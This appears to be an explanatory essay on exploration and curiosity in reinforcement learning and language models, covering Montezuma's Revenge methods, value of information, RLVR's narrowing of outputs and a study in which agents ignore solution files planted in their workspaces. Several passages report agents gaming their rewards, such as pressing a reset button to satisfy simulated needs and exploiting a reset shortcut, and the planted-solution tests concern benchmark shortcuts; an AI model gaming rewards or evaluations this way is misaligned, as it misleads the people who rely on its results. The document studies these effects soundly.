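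| Method | Average score | Special help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with ε-greedy | 0 | None | *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* |
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 | None | Burda and colleagues |
| No bonus, newer learning algorithm | 2,497 | None | Burda and colleagues |
| Average human player | 4,753 | None | Burda and colleagues |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | None | Burda and colleagues |
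| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Saved games | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back | 97,728 | Game-specific information | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore | 1,731,645 | Saved games and game-specific information | Ecoffet and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the methods had different amounts of training and different kinds of help. Loading a saved game is a large advantage. Even without it, the version that had to play its way back did far better than any method that relied on bonuses, though it did have the game-specific information.

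A simulated robot arm allows a closer comparison between Go-Explore and an agent with a count bonus, because both used the same description of the arm's position. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it earned a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore found a way to reach every shelf. The agent with the count bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. Better information about the task can't explain that difference, though Go-Explore's ability to load saved states might explain much of it.

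These older experiments all used networks that began with no knowledge of the world. Whether novelty bonuses help language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge, is a separate question. Researchers are still building on the earlier work. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use the error from random network distillation to measure novelty, but don't train a policy to seek it. They run a group of copies of the game and take a short burst of random actions in each. Copies that die restart from the survivor with the highest score or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar state. They report that this finds high-scoring routes in about a tenth of the steps that standard bonus methods need. They think training a policy on a novelty bonus is wasteful because the bonus keeps changing as the agent learns.

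Both methods direct the search towards unfamiliar states, so they support the second step of the claim for games like this one. Neither gives the agent a reward for novelty, which counts against the view that the third step needs such a reward. Whether an agent could get the same direction by calculating the value of new information is a separate question. Both methods work best where the agent can return to any earlier state, as it can in a simulation but not in a real factory, where it can't undo damage such as a cracked oven.

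### When random trials are enough

Many tasks are easier to explore than the lock. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore, and puts games such as Boxing and Asterix in a group where ε-greedy is enough for a high score. Small changes to the lock show what makes a task easy to explore.

If the agent got a reward after every correct press, it would find each press in about four random tries, and reinforcement would preserve each success while the agent looked for the next. Shortening the code from twenty presses to five would also help, because an agent without any memory would then succeed about once in 1,024 attempts.

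Running many copies in parallel also helps, but only up to a point. A million agents pressing at random would need about 1.1 million attempts each to open the twenty-press lock, which is feasible. Ten more presses would multiply the number of possible codes by about a million and cancel the benefit. Burda and colleagues point out that a random player in Montezuma's Revenge finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Both will therefore happen many times when an algorithm trains on billions of frames. This helps explain why later algorithms reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method, after DQN had scored nothing.

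A demonstration can remove most of the difficulty. The agent starts one press before the end of the demonstrated code, where a random trial has a one in four chance of opening the lock. Once it has learned that press, it starts two presses from the end, and so on back to the beginning, so it needs to find only one new press at each stage. Several teams matched human experts at Montezuma's Revenge by learning from demonstrations. Demonstrations don't help with a strategy nobody has demonstrated, unless the agent produces its own, as Go-Explore does to train its final network.

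Even some games that researchers had classed as hard may not need a bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses with ε-greedy. It found ε-greedy competitive on the hard games other than Montezuma's Revenge, and as good as the more complex methods on games that were mostly easy to explore. The paper suggests that better learning algorithms, rather than better exploration, may have produced much of the earlier progress. The researchers had tuned nearly all the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, so some bonuses might have done better with settings chosen for each game. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt claims that curiosity caused a success when the same algorithm hasn't been tested without it.

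So the second step is too strong as a general statement about finding new strategies. Random trials can find a new strategy if it is short, if the steps towards it are rewarded, or if the agent runs enough trials for a strategy of that length. They become hopeless when a strategy needs many correct steps in a row and the agent gets no sign along the way of whether it is getting closer.

### New to the agent

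A novelty bonus depends on what the agent itself has experienced. The count n(s) includes only the agent's own visits, and f̂ is trained only on screens the agent has seen. An agent that enters the second room of Montezuma's Revenge for the first time earns a bonus, even though people have known about that room for decades. Csaky similarly notes that learning progress depends on what an agent can already sense and understand. A factory agent rewarded for progress might spend months rediscovering things that any engineer already knows.

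The bonus doesn't depend on whether a discovery is useful either. Once the agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the rewards it knew how to get, it often sought out danger. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach, and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The bonus could likewise reward an agent running a factory for cracking an oven, since that is also rare.

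Designers can search for a bonus that fits the task better, but the bonus they find may not work in other environments. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a program searched combinations of four general drives for the one that most helped an agent learn. The resulting bonus helped on the tasks used in the search and on one new task. But when the agent was given a reset action that was absent during the search, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one with only the task reward.

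The formulas don't account for importance. With a bonus of β/√n, the factory agent would earn β the first time it made a batch without an oven, and also β the first time it switched on the lights in an empty storeroom.

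## Whether an agent can explore well without a drive to explore

The third step of the claim is that directed exploration needs curiosity. It needs curious behaviour, but people disagree about whether the agent also needs a curiosity drive. An agent without that drive would have to choose its experiments based on how it could use the results.

### What information is worth

Suppose a known method gives an agent a reward of 10 each time the agent uses it. An untried method has a 0.3 probability of giving 20 every time, and otherwise always gives 0. The agent can find out which is true by trying the method once.

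If the agent will use a method only once, the untried one pays 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average, so trying it loses 4. If the agent has ten uses, it can try the new method once and then keep whichever is better. Each of the other nine uses then pays 20 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7, or 13 on average. The expected total is

6 + 9 × 13 = 123

compared with 100 for staying with the known method.

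The *value of information* is the expected gain from the better later decisions it makes possible. Here it is 0.3 × (20 − 10) × 9 = 27. Subtracting the 4 lost on the trial leaves 23, the difference between 123 and 100. This calculation includes no reward for learning itself. If the new method could never yield more than 9, a trial couldn't change any later decision, so the information would be worth nothing, however surprising.

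A novelty bonus of 5 for the first trial would make a single use of the untried method seem worth 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent would try it and lose 4 on average in real payments. With ten uses, the bonus doesn't change what a far-sighted agent does, because it would have run the trial anyway. But the bonus helps an agent that only considers the next payment. That agent would otherwise never try the new method, and the bonus raises its earnings from 100 to 123 on average.

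The same bonus can also be too small. Suppose the new method has only a one in ten chance of yielding 20, but the agent can choose a method a hundred times. A trial loses 8 on average, and the information is worth 0.1 × 10 × 99 = 99. The short-sighted agent adds the bonus to the expected yield, compares 2 + 5 = 7 with 10, and never runs the trial. To get all these cases right, a designer would have to adjust the bonus to the odds and the number of uses left, which amounts to working out the value of information for the agent.

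### Calculating the best way to explore

A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in. It then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it will learn and how it will use that knowledge. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat the weed, or spend energy crawling to a nearby bush that has a one-in-ten chance of having better food. If later meals matter enough, the best plan is to check the bush, stay if there is food, and otherwise go back to the weed for good. If the next meal matters most, the caterpillar should eat where it is.

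Lidayan and colleagues split the value of being in state s with history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + V_I(s, h)

V(s, h₀) is the value of state s to an agent that has learned nothing yet, and V_I is the value of the information in the agent's history. Walking through an empty part of a maze adds to V_I because it leaves less of the maze to search, while watching a noisy television adds nothing if the agent can't use what it sees.

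They also note that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't always find the best policy, since it explores only when it expects exploring to be worthwhile. Even an agent that explored perfectly could therefore miss a possible invention because it expected too little from the search.

This is a version of the problem that Lopes and Montesano call intractable in general. If the agent can take ten actions and see ten results at each step, the number of histories it has to plan for grows a hundredfold per step and reaches 10⁴⁰ after twenty steps. Some problems have shortcuts, such as slot machines that either pay out or don't, where a count of wins and losses on each machine can replace the full history. Nobody has a summary like that for inventing a production process, and the agent would also need probabilities for processes that nobody has thought of.

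*Posterior sampling*, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, needs much less computation. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with the probability it assigns to each, acts as though that hypothesis were true, and then updates its beliefs. In the example, it draws "the new method yields 20" three times in ten, and tries the method when it does. As the agent becomes more certain, it draws the same hypothesis more often and eventually stops experimenting. It gets no bonus for novelty and never calculates the value of information.

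The table shows the average real payments in the original example, without the bonus itself.

| Rule | One use | Ten uses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher expected payment this time | 10 | 100 |
| The same rule with a novelty bonus of 5 | 6 | 123 |
| Posterior sampling | 8.8 | 116 |
| Full calculation | 10 | 123 |

Posterior sampling falls short in both columns because it does not adjust for how many uses are left. Over ten uses, it still gets most of the benefit of exploring, and for a single use it loses less than the bonus does.

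### The case that an agent needs no drive

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares compares curiosity with survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so a robot that plans to fetch coffee will avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death. Similarly, an AI with difficult goals would probably have to notice what confuses it and study that until it had an explanation it could use. Soares concludes only that the AI must somehow do what curiosity makes people do. He doesn't rule out its developing something like the human drive.

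One objection is that some information has uses that nobody can foresee. A person might dig up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity and find treasure, while an agent that dug only when it could name the benefit would walk past. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that an agent could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to prove useful. It might always investigate a squawking noise in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured dirt only when digging took little effort. The supplement also argues that human curiosity is far from ideal, since it evolved long before science and many students find the real explanation of lightning boring. Even an AI that started with a drive to explore might therefore replace it with a calculation of when exploring is worthwhile.

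This is a good answer for an agent that has records of earlier discoveries. But somebody had to try unlikely ideas before anyone knew which ones were worth trying, and curious people did much of that work. An AI can now start from their records, although these will help less in a field nobody has studied.

Gwern, in a comment under Soares's essay, argues that an AI may not even need to behave curiously. A kitten has to practise pouncing through play because no adult cat can copy its skills into the kitten's brain, but developers could copy a trained robot cat's network into every new body, so the new robots wouldn't need to play. Similarly, copies of an AI could pool what they learn, and they could also learn from recordings of people, who have already tried a great many things, including very foolish ones. Each copy could even commit to a single hypothesis and act on it until it succeeded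 or failed, so that the others learned from the result. This would be posterior sampling across a population, in which no single copy behaves curiously.

The example with two methods shows why pooling helps. Suppose a hundred copies have ten uses each, and each draws its own hypothesis. About thirty will try the new method in the first round and lose a total of 120 on average, whereas a single trial would have lost only 4. But all hundred then know the answer, and they gain 3 on average from each of the remaining 900 uses, or 2,700 in total. Exploring crudely wastes little of that gain, but it would waste a great deal if each trial were expensive, for example if thirty factories each built the same untested plant.

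When neither shared experience nor human data is enough, agents may still learn curious behaviour from the task reward, but Gwern lists conditions for this. The environment has to contain something new but learnable. The agent needs a memory, the ability to use what it learns, and enough time for the benefits of learning to outweigh what it gave up to learn.

### The case that developers will build one in

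Some AI-safety researchers expect developers to write a curiosity drive into an AGI's reward by hand, because in a complex environment the task reward may come too rarely for training to work well without one. Curiosity bonuses are simple to write, researchers already use them on games like Montezuma's Revenge, and even simple animals seem to have a similar drive. The researchers who expect this don't necessarily welcome it, since an AI with the drive might be torn between rescuing someone from a burning house and finding out how people behave when they are on fire.

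Evolution gives this view some support. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as selecting for reward functions that lead to success across many environments. If that process gave animals a curiosity drive, a similar search for AI reward functions might produce one too. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a small-scale search of this kind. But a search that can change only the reward bonus will find the bonus that best helps a given learner, so it can't show that a learner with a better memory or more foresight would need one.

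A commenter under Soares's essay asks how an agent becomes able to plan its own exploration. A superintelligent agent could investigate things purely because the results would be useful, but it has to become intelligent first. Until then, a curiosity drive lets it improve by playing freely.

This objection is about learning, and it accepts that a capable agent could do without the drive. Some people who consider the drive essential early in training think that developers could plausibly switch it off later. They point out that a chess program needs no separate drive to protect its queen, because it can learn when losing the queen is bad. People sometimes read a very boring book because they need the information in it. So most of the disagreement is about how to train an AGI, and experiments can help settle it.

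### Learning to explore from the task reward alone

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether an agent trained only to maximize reward would explore. Their agent played slot machines with three arms. Each machine kept the same odds for a random number of episodes, thirty on average in the main test, before a new one replaced it. The agent was a small language model that they trained to predict the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards.

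On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with perfect knowledge of the odds, the agent scored 0.70, posterior sampling 0.61, and ε-greedy 0.50. When the agent's memory could hold only a little of the record, it scored about zero.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge without a bonus if tasks recur and the agent remembers them, which fits Gwern's conditions. Their evidence is weaker for recurrence than for memory. When the machine lasted only one episode on average, the agent's score fell to 0.04, but the score for posterior sampling also fell to about zero, because information was out of date almost immediately. The low score therefore doesn't show that the agent had stopped exploring.

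They had also expected the agent to need training that counted rewards from later episodes, but on the slot machines it did about as well without it. They suggest, but haven't established, that this was because the network's varied outputs happened to imitate posterior sampling. In a grid where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes, counting later rewards raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67. Even then, the agent sometimes never found the goal, and in the worst cases it kept walking into walls.

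Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent only on recordings of random actions, and before each test they filled its memory with more random experience. Random actions quickly reveal which of three arms gives the most reward, but they would almost never open the lock with a code of twenty presses. The experiment shows that a finished agent can explore without a drive, at least in simple environments, but not how to train one when random actions find nothing.

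### How training can discourage exploration

When an agent learns from its own choices, training on total reward can teach it not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, used a slot machine whose first arm always paid 0.5. The other arms averaged 0, but some paid more than 0.5. With a hundred pulls, an agent should try the other arms first and then keep pulling the best one. RL², an established method that trains one policy to maximise total reward, learned in four out of five runs to pull only the first arm, which earned it 50, while posterior sampling earned 123.

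The example with two methods shows how this happens. Suppose an agent early in training tries the new method, but afterwards picks the better one only with probability q. Its later uses pay 13 on average when it picks correctly and 3 when it doesn't, so ten uses pay

6 + 9 × (13q + 3(1 − q)) = 33 + 90q

This beats 100 only if q is above about 0.74. An agent that still picks at random gets 78, so training reinforces the known method. The agent then runs fewer trials, so it has fewer chances to learn how to use the results. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem.

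A novelty bonus doesn't necessarily teach an agent to explore well. Norman and Clune tested HyperX, which adds such a bonus early in training and gradually removes it. In one test, a dark grid, two-thirds of the hidden objects gave a penalty, so exploring increased the total reward only if the agent later returned to the good objects. HyperX scored −0.2, while RL² scored 0.2 by barely moving.

Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, scored 2.0. It trains two policies and combines them only after training. The first tries to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode. The second explores, and training reinforces its behaviour when the first policy does better afterwards. In a more complex maze, First-Explore scored 0.47 out of a possible 0.64 or so, while HyperX scored 0.07 and RL² learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing.

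The exploring policy has its own objective, so one could say that it has a drive to explore. That drive differs from curiosity because the policy gets credit only when its discoveries help to earn more reward, so it would gain nothing from watching a noisy television. The drawback of separating exploration from exploitation is that the exploring policy ignores any penalties it runs into. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trying a new recipe might damage the kitchen or endanger people.

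### What a bonus makes up for

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested when a curiosity-like reward helps and when it is redundant. They simulated a bird that looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors and could plan a fixed number of steps ahead. For each planning depth from zero to nine steps, they searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently.

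With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever the rewards were. With eight steps or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the extra reward added nothing. In between, the extra reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In a second version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached it and didn't remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate far less than a bird that moved at random. Adding the reward for neglected actions raised its average to 0.075 worms per step. A bird that instead remembered where it had looked ate 0.115 per step, so better memory helped more than the extra reward.

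A bird with enough foresight and memory did at least as well without the extra reward, so the reward was never necessary. But planning eight steps ahead was enough only because the bird's world had nine squares. No agent can plan every step of inventing a technology, so real agents will always have limits that an extra reward might help with. Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as agents become less limited.

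Lidayan and colleagues explain such results by noting that common learning algorithms ignore the value of information, and a bonus can correct for this. They also show how to design bonuses that stop mattering once the agent has explored. In one test, an agent had a hundred levers, only one of which gave a reward. Its bonus depended on how many different levers it had tried, which can't rise once it has tried them all. The agent tried more levers early on and still settled on the one that gave the reward. When the bonus was for varied behaviour instead, the agent kept switching between that lever and the others, because it could keep earning the bonus forever.

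A limited bonus can still go wrong. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a different kind of drive, which rewards an agent for reducing its simulated needs. The total reward in each episode is limited, but a standard learning algorithm still learned to press a button that reset the needs.

### What the finished agent needs and what its training needs

A finished agent needs to investigate things when the results are likely to be useful. It can do this by estimating the value of information, by sampling hypotheses, or by following habits it learned because they were rewarded. None of these methods requires a curiosity drive, so the third step of the claim is false if "curiosity" means a drive.

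Training needs experience varied enough to contain something worth learning. Developers can get it with a novelty bonus, but also with random actions, saved positions, many copies that share results, recordings of people, or a separate explorer like the one in First-Explore. Each of these alternatives fails on some tasks, so for a given project a bonus might need the least computing power, or even be the only option that works with the computing power available.

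So the case for a drive to explore shows that it can be convenient early in learning, but not that it is necessary. Developers may still build one in, as predicted, because they often use whatever works.

If they do, training with a bonus might leave the finished agent seeking novelty for its own sake, or it might teach the agent to investigate only when that is useful. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* accepts that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random could develop its own instincts and desires about information.

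To check this with the single-use example, developers could remove the bonus and offer the agent an untried method that loses 4 on average, making clear that it will never be able to use the result. An agent that values information only for its uses should refuse. If the agent accepts, it may have a drive to explore or it may have misjudged the odds, so the developers would have to vary the possible gains and losses and see whether it keeps accepting an average loss to learn the result.

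## How far pretraining replaces exploration in language models

The agents that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge started with no knowledge of the world, so they had to discover everything by trial and error. Developers first pretrain language models to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. A pretrained model already tends to take sensible actions before anyone rewards it for a task. If this tendency is strong enough, a model might find good strategies just by making many ordinary attempts, without directed exploration or curiosity.

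### How far good guesses can reach

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model picks the right step 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent and one wrong step ruins an attempt, it succeeds in about 12 per cent of attempts (0.9²⁰). It would then have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, without any curiosity. An agent pressing buttons at random on the combination lock, which also took 20 steps, needed about a trillion attempts.

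With 200 steps, the same model succeeds less than once in a billion attempts. Better pretraining could raise its accuracy to 99 per cent per step, which would bring its success rate back to 13 per cent. But at 2,000 steps it would succeed only about once in 500 million attempts. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. For longer tasks, it needs some way to direct its search.

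Correcting errors can help even more. If the agent notices a fraction d of its wrong steps and can undo them and try again, its chance of getting past each step rises from 0.9 to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − d))

| Errors the agent notices and undoes | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| Half | 1 in 50,000 |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 80% |

An agent that reliably notices its mistakes can finish long tasks without clever exploration, as long as it can undo those mistakes. Some mistakes, such as cracking an oven, can't be undone.

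The calculation also assumes that every step is equally easy. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of the first 19 steps right, but only a one-in-a-million chance on the 20th. It would then succeed about once in 7 million attempts. A strategy that nobody has demonstrated may well contain a step like this, because pretraining bases the model's probabilities on what people have written. Noticing errors wouldn't help much, since the agent would still have to reject about a million wrong steps before it found the right one.

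### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can raise a model's odds by training it on its own attempts. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, usually shortened to RLVR, a program can check the answer, as it can for many problems in maths and coding. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a score r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
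3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the push for attempt i is its *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

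If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although such problems are the ones it most needs to learn from. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8 per cent of the time. Pretraining therefore determines both the model's first guesses and which problems it can learn from.

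### Why the attempts become more alike

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's attempts solve a problem by a common method and 1 per cent solve it by a rare one. A group of eight attempts will include the common method 98 per cent of the time and the rare method only 8 per cent of the time, so most updates strengthen the common method in groups where the rare one is absent. Because the probabilities add up to 1, making one answer more likely takes probability away from the others, including correct answers that the model didn't write.

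Penalising a wrong answer does the opposite, because the probability that answer loses goes to other outputs. This may explain the earlier findings, described in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), that reinforcing right answers narrowed a model's output while penalising wrong ones preserved its variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes the loss of variety mainly to the text that training makes more likely.

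Once a model nearly always solves a problem, further training on it adds almost nothing to what the model can solve, but still narrows its output by concentrating probability on the solutions it already produces most often. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calls this overtraining.

The narrowing also affects problems that the model rarely solves. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), two small models answered each question 256 times. Training made their final answers less varied at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the original models almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer, which made a right one even less likely.

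According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), raising the *temperature* during training, which makes a model's choices more random, only delays the loss of variety.

### Whether training finds anything new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that the *base model*, the version before this training, couldn't. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded, a measure known as *pass@k*. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

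1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B however often it tries.

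Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, coding and problems that involve images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the rate with 256 attempts.

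With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. In one set of school maths problems, the base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that it had solved but usually got wrong. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

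Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways to reason. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what it could solve. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could do the same, and suggest that current methods may explore too poorly, or may need tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns.

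But the phrase "could already produce" is vague unless it specifies a number of attempts, because, as they acknowledge, even random text would eventually contain the right solution. Suppose a base model would write a certain proof once in ten million attempts, and training makes it write the proof routinely. One could say that the model could already produce the proof, or that training discovered it. The second description is more useful to anyone who wants the proof.

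In reply, *ProRL* (2025) argued that longer training can extend a model's range. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported lasting gains on some hard coding tasks and some tasks unlike those in training, but no further gains on others. The survey suggests that conflicting results often depend on how well the base model already suits the task.

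*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports both patterns in a single trillion-parameter model. The model's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its chance of succeeding in a single attempt kept rising. The paper's explanation is that training first brings out methods that were dormant after pretraining, and then makes the model use them reliably.

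Other results from 2026 still favour the sceptics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. It concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. But in a set of thirty problems, a drop of that size would come from one problem, which is weak support for such a general conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models and attributes their improvement to changes in what they output rather than in how they represent arithmetic errors.

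A model's average score can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, because it may forget how to solve others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses this to reconcile the two sides. It finds that training barely changes the features a model learned in pretraining, so most of the improvement comes on easy problems. Practice on hard problems can extend what the model can solve, but the model then forgets how to solve some easy ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* likewise reports that training a model only on problems it had failed in every observed attempt raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is compatible with the zero-advantage problem, because a model that has failed every attempt so far may still have a small chance of succeeding on the next one.

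Preventing forgetting may therefore matter as much as finding new solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving this ability, although the tests covered only one model family and two maths benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues instead gave the model help from a stronger one. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it hadn't solved in 256. They trained it briefly on the stronger model's solutions to these twenty, then continued with ordinary RLVR. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points compared with the base models, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. So a few demonstrations can get a model past the point where it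 learns nothing. But the demonstrations have to come from something that can already solve the problem, and no such teacher exists for an invention.

As with novelty bonuses, what is new to a model may not be new to people. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a trained model does something unexpected, it is usually unclear whether the behaviour was absent before training, rare, or already present in the pretraining data. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training can match different problems to different strategies the model saw in pretraining, which is useful but isn't invention. The benchmarks in this dispute use problems whose answers people already know, so even the most favourable results don't show a model going beyond what people know. It is still an open question whether the same training could find a strategy that nobody has demonstrated.

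### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

If variety shrinks because training favours familiar answers, developers could give the model extra reward for unfamiliar ones. In *CDE* ("Curiosity-Driven Exploration"), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to measure familiarity by counting. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same few cells or their neighbours, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

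They then used the model's own probabilities. If an answer o contains T *tokens* (words or parts of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(oₜ | the question and the text so far)

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token. An answer full of unlikely tokens has a high B. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

Here r is the score for correctness, α scales the bonus, and κ caps it at a fraction of the score. The weight ω falls during training, so the model explores more at the beginning.

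To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score −1, ω and α are both 1, and κ is 4.

| Answer | Score | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and unfamiliar | 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Right and familiar | 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Wrong and unfamiliar | −1 | 0.6 | −0.75 |
| Wrong and familiar | −1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |

The model gains most from right answers it wouldn't normally give and loses most from confident mistakes. Because of the cap, a strange wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. The bonus also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails, since the wrong answers no longer have equal rewards. That wouldn't work if wrong answers scored 0, because the cap would then reduce their bonus to 0.

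Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus that is larger where the predictions of several *critics* differ more. Each critic predicts how much reward an answer will earn, and each is trained on a different sample of past attempts. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus matches the one a count-based method would give.

These methods improved results by about 3 points on AIME, a difficult maths competition. A novelty bonus can therefore help language models too, but a gain of that size doesn't suggest that they need one. Amayuelas and colleagues also object to calling the bonus curiosity, because a bonus for unlikely text measures how varied a model's output is, not what the model has learned about the world. This objection applies less to the critics, which predict a score that comes from outside the model.

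### Agents that find an answer and ignore it

The calculation for long tasks depends on agents noticing when something isn't as they expected. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested a closely related ability by putting complete solutions in plain view of the agents. In two benchmarks, they put the solution in the agent's working folder as a file called "solution.sh". In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

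They then counted how often agents saw the solution or its description, and how often they opened, ran or requested it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw it | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. The gap was widest on AppWorld, where the description appeared in every GLM-4.7 run but the model used the command in only 0.3 per cent of them.

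Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote after they saw the solution but didn't use it. Most often, the agents didn't mention the solution. The model found no run in which an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 5 per cent of these runs the agent said that it preferred its own approach. Training against cheating could still have played some part, because what an agent writes may not reveal everything that influenced it. But agents on Terminal-Bench used the solution at almost the same rate even when the file had the innocent name "README.md".

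The agents could use the solutions when something drew their attention to them. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37 per cent of runs. This rose to 53 per cent when it was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95 per cent when it was told to run the file. The rate also rose with more time to reason, from 11 per cent at the lowest setting to 37 per cent at the highest. Raising the temperature, which makes behaviour more random, made almost no difference.

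Training on a narrow range of tasks seems to make things worse. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set. On the original AppWorld benchmark, the narrow version solved 44 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, against 35 per cent for the broad one. With ten attempts, the narrow version solved 62 per cent and the broad one 64 per cent. That gap is small, but the narrow version also used the planted solutions less often on both benchmarks used to compare the two.

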